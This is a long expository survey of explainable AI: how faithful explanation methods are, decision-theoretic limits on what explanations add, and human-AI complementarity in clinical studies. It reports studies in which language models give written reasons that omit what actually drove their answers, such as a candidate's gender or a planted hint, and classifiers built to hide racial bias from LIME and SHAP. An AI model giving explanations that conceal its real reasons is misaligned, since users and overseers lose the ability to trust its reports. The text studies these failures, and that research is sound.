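Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction. It is hard to measure because people usually don't know the true reasons for the prediction, which is why they need an explanation.

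One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose reasons are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any product review. Their method, LIME, recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is a good result, but the models were simple enough to understand without LIME.

Another test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. A model may behave unpredictably when features are missing, so a variant called Remove and Retrain trains the model again without them. This requires access to the training process, which a hospital that bought its software won't have, and the retrained model differs from the one being explained.

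A third test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a related case. If a model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis cites the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient, and an experimenter can check whether the model gives one.

Running the method again is also a useful check, because LIME removes parts at random and two runs on the same patient can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a test on 120 cases in which numerical features were grouped into ranges, as when exact ages become age bands. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. With only three ranges, SHAP's explanations changed by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list. Some explanations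 changed substantially even though the prediction did not. But the top features never changed, so a doctor who reads only the first three bars would not have noticed the changes. LIME's score for how well its simple model fits also stayed nearly constant while the explanations differed, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

Software errors can also make explanations wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading the most obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, so that evidence for a prediction appeared as evidence against it. The researchers noticed the error because they were testing explanations against the model's behaviour.

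### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One described a loan refusal where the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

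Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations.

How much the methods agreed depended heavily on the data. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, they agreed fairly well about the top five, but any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement couldn't have fallen below 0.6. When the researchers compared the order of all seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photos, LIME and SHAP agreed closely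 on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods answer different questions, as with the two sets of numbers for the knee. But users rarely know which question an explanation answers. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

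Explanations can differ even when they all come from one method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied only SHAP to different types of model, and models that made the same predictions still got different explanations. These explanations can all be faithful, because models can reach the same prediction in different ways. A bar chart beside a diagnosis therefore shows what one model used, and another equally accurate model might have used something else.

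Explanations can also be made to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that based their decisions on race alone, yet both methods still produced innocuous-looking explanations for them.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Written reasons are much easier to read than a bar chart, and they resemble those a colleague would give. But a language model writes its explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

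In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a line about their strengths, was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

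Matton and colleagues scored how well a model's explanations reflect what influences its answers. They altered or removed one piece of information in a question at a time, measured how far the model's answers shifted, and correlated those effects with how often the explanations mentioned each piece. A score of 1 means that the explanations most often mention the information that most affects the answers. On 30 medical exam questions, three models scored between 0.30 and 0.50, with wide margins of error. In one question, about a cheerleader who had collapsed at practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

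In a popular test for newer models, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning, but in only about 28.6% of the answers written for the user. This gap matters because a doctor or loan officer using a model's advice will often see only the answer.

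These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 responses with three automatic methods. A keyword search classed 74.4% of them as faithful, and adding a panel of language models as judges raised this to 82.6%. The figure was 69.7% under a stricter judge, which assessed whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the panel and seventh under the stricter judge. Comparing Chen's figures with Young's is therefore of little use, though every scoring method found a substantial share of unfaithful responses.

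*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other experiments that interfere with the chain of thought. The experimenter can demand an answer before any reasoning, insert a mistake, rephrase the steps or replace them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after a mistake or filler, the model probably didn't need the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. This suggests that the steps a model writes for a long calculation are more likely to be faithful than the reasons it gives for a quick judgement about a job applicant.

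The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted what each model would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

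(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from another model that gave the same answer, even when that model was stronger. So a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

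Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

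Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable alternative. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviours from real use and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The model Gemma 3 misread what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts when the code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, but only once in 30 when the names were neutral. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict the effect of such edits, with or without one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, and none of the tools improved the predictions. Editing the prompt did show that the misleading names caused Gemma's error, and a user who doubts a written reason can often run the same kind of test by changing the fact it cites and asking again.

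### Models that need no separate explanation

One way to avoid the uncertainty of post-hoc explanations is to use models that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) summarises the main reason, which is that a post-hoc method only approximates the model and may misrepresent it. Interpretable models include short decision trees, scoring sheets that add up points, and additive models, which draw one curve per feature and sum the results. The explanation of such a model's prediction is the calculation itself, so it is necessarily faithful to the model.

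On data in tables, these models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, and an additive model did so 90.0% of the time. For predicting reoffending, research that the insurance paper cites found no loss of accuracy. Scans are harder because a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* draws the opposite conclusion from Rudin's, because on its datasets a black box with good post-hoc explanations kept the extra accuracy and lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

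Evidence that better explanations of a model lead to better decisions is weak. In the studies they reviewed, Fok and Weld found no significant difference in decision performance between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports that experiments also conflict on whether weights or rules are easier for people to use.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test, which consisted of four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

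People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. They didn't follow the model significantly more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model on two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which it priced far too high. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference nearly disappeared.

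## What an explanation can add to a decision

The apartment experiments showed that people can understand a model better without making better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) judge explanations only by how much they improve decisions. Before testing an explanation on people, they ask how much a perfect decision maker could gain from it, and they prove that this gain is often zero.

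### The value of information

The main example is a physician who has to decide whether a patient needs an invasive biopsy. Guo and colleagues break the decision into parts:

- The state is what the physician doesn't know, here whether the patient has the disease.
- The actions are the possible choices, biopsy or no biopsy.
- The payoff is a score for each combination. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1, either way.
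- The signals are what the physician can see before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation.

The average score of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so a biopsy is the better choice when that probability is above ε, the decision threshold. At ε = 0.5, missing the disease is as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

An ideal decision maker knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Nobody decides like this, but *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) points out that the ideal is a benchmark and doesn't assume that people are rational.

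To illustrate the benchmark, suppose ε is 0.5 and 40% of patients have the disease. Without X-rays, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and a biopsy for no one scores 0.5, so the best available score is 0.5. Now suppose half of the patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and 70% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. The ideal decision maker does a biopsy only on the patients with a shadow, which scores 0.7 on average for them and 0.5 for the others, or 0.6 overall. The X-ray's value of information is the gain of 0.1.

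In symbols, the best average payoff with signal *V* is

*R*(*V*) = Σ over *v* of *p*(*v*) × max over *a* of [ Σ over *s* of *p*(*s* | *v*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

where *v* is what the signal shows, *a* an action, *s* a state and *u* the payoff. The value of information is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), and *R*(∅) is the best average payoff without any signal.

This value is never negative, because the ideal decision maker can always ignore the signal. But people can do worse with more information, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives misinterpretation as one reason. An informative signal can still have no value. If the risk were 45% with a shadow and 35% without, the X-ray would change the probability of disease, but "no biopsy" would remain the better choice for every patient.

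### Why an ideal decision maker gains nothing from an explanation

Suppose the physician can see all the features that the model uses, as well as its prediction. The software calculates an explanation from those features and that prediction. An ideal decision maker in the physician's place would gain nothing from the explanation, for the following reasons:

1. Take all the patients with the same features and the same prediction, say 100 patients with a shadow and a predicted risk of 0.7. Of these, 70 have the disease.
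2. The explanation depends only on the features and the prediction, so all 100 patients get the same one. It might be a map that colours the shadow red.
3. The map therefore can't separate the 70 from the 30. The probability of disease was 0.7 before the physician saw it and is still 0.7 afterwards.
4. Since the probability is the same, the best action and its expected payoff are the same too.
5. This holds for every other group of patients, so the average payoff over all patients also stays the same.

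Write *X* for the features, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation. Then

*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*), and so *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

Guo and colleagues get this result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about garbling, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes as adding noise to a signal. Blackwell proved that garbling a signal can never raise its value, whatever the decision. A person can calculate the explanation from the features and the prediction, or discard it if given all three. Each of these two sets of signals can therefore be made from the other, so they have the same value.

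The theorem allows for noise, so it also covers LIME, whose explanations vary from run to run because of random choices that have nothing to do with whether the patient is ill. It also covers explanations that show similar past cases. These contain actual diagnoses, but the ideal decision maker already knows how often patients like this one are ill, so seeing three more examples adds no information.

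By the same reasoning, the prediction is redundant too, because an ideal physician who sees everything the model saw could work out the risk without the model. Actual doctors are far from this ideal, since no human can work out the risk from the pixels of an X-ray.

### Who can benefit

If an explanation improves someone's decisions, either they weren't making full use of the information they already had, or the explanation gave them new information.

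The simpler case is when the model uses features that the person can't see. Suppose a physician sees the model's risk estimate of 0.7 but not the blood tests it used, and the explanation attributes most of the risk to a raised heart marker. The physician knows that this patient has kidney failure, which can raise the same marker, and so lowers the estimate. The explanation helped by giving the physician a missing fact, and showing the blood results on the screen would have done the same.

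When a person can already see all the information, an explanation can help only by making that information easier to use. Guo and colleagues describe a person who perceives the evidence imperfectly, such as a tired physician who misses a faint shadow. A map that colours the shadow makes it easier to notice. They also describe someone who judges the probabilities correctly but often picks the wrong action, perhaps for lack of time. This person might compare the features the explanation highlights with the ones they expected, and adopt the model's answer when the two match.

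An explanation also doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but can't read any human language. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with that label, but can't tell whether the label is right. Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model can't improve a decision more than the prediction alone does if the person has no knowledge of the task.

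Someone who knows the task can use an explanation to look for the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a person can assess whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. For example, a judge might distrust a prediction of reoffending that relies on the defendant's race, or one that treats education as increasing the risk.

People can misjudge whether a model's reason is relevant. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, one model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Paid writers had invented the fakes about hotels in Chicago, and people who make up a stay tend to name the city because they can't name the street. A reader who dismissed the clue because it seemed absurd would have rejected good advice.

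### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities to measure how much an explanation could help and how much it does. Suppose the physicians in the made-up example miss the shadow on a fifth of the X-rays that have one, and think they see one on a fifth of those that don't. They do a biopsy whenever they think they see a shadow. Half of all patients get a biopsy, 58% of those have the disease, and the physicians score 0.54 on average. With a coloured map, they make half as many mistakes and their average score rises to 0.57.

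| Value | What it measures | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most that anyone could gain from the features | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | How much of that is missing from people's unaided decisions | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | What people gain when they get the explanation | *B*(with) − *B*(without) | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

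*B* is the average payoff that people achieve, ideally in an experiment that gives the explanation to a random half of them. *R*(*A*) is the payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees only the person's unaided decision, *A*. *R*(*A*) can differ from the person's own score. A physician who did a biopsy on exactly the wrong half of the patients would score 0.3, but *R*(*A*) would be 0.6, because an ideal decision maker would do the opposite. *R*(*A*) therefore measures how much information is in people's decisions, even if they act on it badly.

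The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given decision because, as the proof shows, no explanation can raise the maximum set by the features. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues split the value into two parts. The first, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), is what an ideal decision maker would gain from the explanation alone, without the X-ray. The second, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*), is the rest, which a person can get only by looking at the X-ray.

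The ceiling is too low if people know things that aren't in the data, like the surgeon's old repair in the referral letter. Guo and colleagues propose a test for this kind of knowledge, which Meehl illustrated with his broken-leg example. If an ideal decision maker does better with the model's features and the person's decisions than with the features alone, the person has information that the model doesn't.

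The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can exceed the theoretic value only if people without the explanation did worse than someone who ignored every signal. Guo and colleagues consider that a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the disease is would have helped them too.

### The biopsy example with hospital data

Guo and colleagues estimated the first two values from MIMIC, a research database of US hospital records. The state was cardiac dysfunction, which they defined by two blood markers, and the model predicted it from chest X-rays. They set ε at 0.5 as a demonstration. No two X-rays are identical, so a simple calculation would put every patient in a group of one and make the ideal decision maker look perfect. To avoid this, they grouped similar cases and checked the results on cases they had set aside.

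The theoretic value was about 0.12. A physician who never does a biopsy scores 0.5, so perfect use of the X-rays would raise the average payoff by roughly a quarter. The true maximum gain may be higher, because clustering discards detail. An explanation could help here, but the estimate doesn't show that any explanation would.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with the opposite predicted label. On their own, the similar cases carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but all four were well below 0.12, and most of the possible gain was in the X-ray.

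The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the unaided decisions contained almost no useful information. But Guo and colleagues generated those decisions by applying rules to the radiologists' written reports, so the figure illustrates the method and is poor evidence about doctors.

The same calculation, applied to actual physicians' decisions, could guide the design of explanations. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests drawing people's attention to signals that the model's prediction reflects but their own decisions don't.

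### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the recommendation is correct. They judge success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the model together perform better than either does alone.

In one example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person can either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than finding a path. Checking a solution is also quick in many computer science problems where finding one may take exponentially long.

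The same kind of explanation can let a person check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, one AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives Ulm as the birthplace, so the person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The highlights look convincing, but the review goes on to criticise the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find this out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

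In the first experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 340 people had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 grids), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

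A path written out as "left, up, right" and so on didn't help at any maze size, although it contained the same information. People evidently check when checking takes much less effort than solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The design favoured checking, because the path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right.

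### When a check works in only one direction

Outside such an experiment, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the answer "yes" is wrong, because the maze may still have another way out. A good path does confirm the answer. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

Changing the question can also remove the benefit of an explanation. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A path to the exit it names shows that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. Even then, people would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

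Fok and Weld think that feature-based explanations can rarely confirm an answer, and that at best they can expose a serious error. For example, if a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations seldom expose errors in this way.

In a "plausible but wrong" failure, the model makes a mistake for a reason that looks good, so the explanation gives the person no cause for doubt. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which people judged a language model's answers with or without highlighted facts. Highlights cut the time they took by nearly a quarter. They also raised people's accuracy from 78.8% to 84.5% when the model was right, but lowered it when the model was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled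 wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

The other failure is when the model is right for the wrong reason. The classifier that detected snow labelled some wolves correctly, and a person who saw the snow highlighted might have rejected a correct label. A more careful person would realise that a bad reason doesn't make the label wrong, but would then have to identify the animal without the model's help.

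Better evidence can help people reach correct answers both when an AI is right and when it is wrong. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that shows people the evidence behind the answers of a web agent, an AI that looks things up on websites. The share of people who submitted a correct answer rose from 89.3% to 96.4% when the agent was right, and from 60.7% to 67.9% when it was wrong.

People also have to look at the evidence, and an explanation can make them look at it less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and most found these documents the most useful thing on the screen, but they used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed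 that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check.

Some answers are too long for a person to check in full. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a few spot checks are enough. In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks some of the schedule's requirements at random. If one of 20 requirements is broken, the organiser must check 19 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so spot checks save almost no work. For some mathematical claims, however, a single random check has at least a 50% chance of exposing an error, and five checks leave at most about a 3% chance of missing it.

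The person doing the checking also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues study a rule under which the person rejects a claim if any check fails. Someone who gets each check right 95% of the time would reject about 40% of true claims after ten checks. By checking more, a person therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

### Can an explanation help without revealing the answer?

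Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation needs to be checkable only when the explanation itself reveals the state. An explanation that reveals little about it can still be useful if it helps people make better use of what they know, for instance by showing that the model is unreliable on this kind of case.

Suppose the model gives the knee with the old repair a 0.8 chance of a tear. If operating on a healthy knee has a loss of 2 and leaving a tear alone has a loss of 1, an operation is worthwhile when the chance of a tear is above two-thirds. A coloured map shows that the model reacted to a bright line on the meniscus, which reminds the radiologist of the repair mentioned in the referral letter. Suppose only 30% of repaired knees with this score have a tear. Operating then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The map has led the radiologist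 to a much better decision, which is to wait, although it's still uncertain whether this patient has a tear.

Fok and Weld could reply that the map did help the radiologist check the advice, since they describe verification as a spectrum and accept that partial help can be enough. The knee case is still a counterexample to their theory if verification means establishing whether the advice is correct. A broader definition, which counts anything that changes how far a person should believe the advice, would make the theory nearly true by definition.

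Researchers still disagree about how often explanations work like this in practice. Guo and colleagues have shown that it is possible, but they have little evidence that it happens. When they reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even randomly highlighted words improved people's accuracy, perhaps because any highlighting made people follow the model, which was much better at the task than they were.

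Published experiments support Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people check the recommendation. The two researchers list 29 results from earlier research and judge that the explanation allowed checking in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. A looser definition of checking would have moved some of the failures into the group that allowed it.

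## Comparing the assisted person with the person and the model alone

Fok and Weld counted an experiment as a success only if it showed complementary performance. The usual score for a model, test accuracy, is simpler. It is the share of correct predictions on cases not used in training.

When a model decides alone, its test accuracy comes close to measuring success, provided that the new cases resemble those in the test. But when a person decides with the model's advice, test accuracy doesn't measure how often that advice turns a wrong decision into a right one.

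*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives two extreme examples. In one, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the model use different evidence, and each flags 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. Taken by itself, a flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%, which is high enough to justify it. In the other example, the model mostly summarises the same X-ray that an expert is already reading. It might do very well on a test and still add almost nothing to what the expert can see.

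### Two standards of success

An evaluation therefore needs to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone and the assisted person, preferably on the same cases. If the assisted person is more accurate than the person alone, the advice helped. Complementary performance also requires the assisted person to be more accurate than the model alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that advice can look successful when assisted people are compared with people alone, but not when they are compared with the model alone. It compares eight earlier studies in which advice with explanations had improved people's decisions. In one of them, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Assisted people did not do better than the model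 alone in any of the eight studies.

In those studies, the AI was usually so much more accurate than the people that they had few of its errors to correct. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked test cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. When the task was to judge whether a beer review was positive or negative, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. This shows that complementary performance is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers chose cases that made it easier to achieve.

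### Eight patterns of right and wrong

The three accuracies show whether advice worked but not why. To find out why, Campagner and colleagues record, for each decision, whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight patterns. In pattern 101, for example, the person's first answer was right, the model's was wrong, and the final answer was right.

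| Pattern | What happened | Knee readings |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everyone was wrong throughout | 82 |
| 001 | The person corrected an error that the model shared | 1 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against the model | 238 |
| 011 | The person switched to the model's right answer | 46 |
| 100 | The person switched to the model's wrong answer | 21 |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer against the model | 202 |
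| 110 | The person gave up a right answer that the model shared | 11 |
| 111 | Everyone was right throughout | 947 |

The counts for the patterns that start with 1 add up to the radiologists' score without advice, 1,181 of the 1,548 readings. Those with 1 in the middle add up to the model's score, 1,242, and those that end in 1 add up to the assisted radiologists' score, 1,196. The radiologists got 15 more readings right with advice than without it, and the model alone got 46 more right than the assisted radiologists.

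The condition for beating both comes from subtracting these totals. Let each code stand for the number of readings with that pattern. The assisted person's total is 001 + 011 + 101 + 111, and the model's is 010 + 011 + 110 + 111. Two patterns appear in both and cancel, which leaves

assisted − model = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The same subtraction for the person alone gives

assisted − person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

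The bracket (101 − 010) counts the times the person was right to overrule the model, minus the times they were wrong to do so. The bracket (011 − 100) does the same for switches to the model's answer. The bracket (001 − 110) covers cases where the person and the model were both right or both wrong at first, and the person then changed their answer. On a yes-or-no question, that means going against an answer the two had agreed on, which is rare and happened in only 12 of the knee readings.

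If it never happens, complementary performance comes down to two conditions:

- Human correction (101 > 010): when the person overrules the model, the person is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic correction (011 > 100): when the person switches to the model's answer, the model is right more often than not.

Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient as long as the person never goes against a shared answer. In the knee study, the human correction condition was not met, with 202 good overrides against 238 bad ones, but the algorithmic correction condition was, with 46 good switches against 21 bad. The full sums are (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46 and (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15, which match the differences in the totals.

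When the model is more accurate than the person, human correction is the only condition that needs checking. The cases where only the model is right (010 + 011) then outnumber those where only the person is right (100 + 101), so 011 must be larger than 100 whenever 101 is larger than 010. A hospital whose model is more accurate than its staff can therefore check one figure, the share of overrides that are right. That share has to be above half, and in the knee study it was 46%.

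If the radiologists had avoided 47 of the 238 bad overrides, about a fifth, and changed nothing else, they would have beaten both the model and their own unaided score.

### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues made the same count for seven sets of clinical results. In all seven, clinicians answered, saw the AI's output, and then gave a final answer. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the others. The override shares below are calculated from their counts.

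| Study | Person alone | Model alone | Assisted person | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
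| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The last three studies showed complementary performance. These results are better than usual. Ferrario and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that assisted people did not on average beat the better of the person alone and the model alone. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with seven orthopaedists and only 12 images.

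In the four studies without complementary performance, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and in the other three it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that when a model is much better than its users, the users come to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting its remaining errors.

Their own counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four studies that failed, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of the cases where only the clinician or only the model was right, and most of those overrides were mistakes. In the colorectal study, which succeeded, clinicians kept their own answer in only 47% of such cases.

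A simpler explanation is that a better model is harder to overrule correctly. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept their answer in 85% of the disagreements where they were right and 63% of those where the model was right, so they had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. But the model was right in 68% of the disagreements, so most of their overrides were still wrong. With the same judgement and a weaker model, they could have passed the test. The trap that Campagner and colleagues describe may be more common where people see the advice before they have formed a view, but none of these studies tested that.

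"Person alone" here means the person's first answer, so the final answer reflects a second look as well as the model's advice. This matters most in the colitis study, where clinicians' final answers included 70 more correct readings than their first answers. In 52 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the model was also wrong, and in 15 they abandoned a right answer that the model shared. Together, these changes account for a net gain of 37 correct readings, more than half of the total. The advice may have prompted clinicians to rethink their answers, but some might have corrected themselves without it. A control group that gets a second look without advice would separate the effect of the advice from that of the second look.

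### Different errors make room for improvement

Even a person who always knew whom to believe could only fix the errors that one party makes and the other doesn't. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formula for this room for improvement:

room = the smaller of Pr(only the person is right) and Pr(only the model is right)

A perfect chooser between the person's answer and the model's is right whenever either answer is right. It improves on the better party only in the cases that the weaker party alone gets right, which are fewer than those that the better party alone gets right. In the knee-scan readings, only the radiologists were right in 223 and only the model was right in 284, so a perfect chooser would have been right in 223 more readings than the model, a gain of 14 percentage points.

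Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy could improve by choosing between people's answers and a model's. They used 3,957 questions that people might face when they oversee AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. They collected answers from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people on each question. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers left out tasks on which models already did well, which makes the possible gain look larger than it would across all such work, because a model that is right 98% of the time can improve by at most two points.

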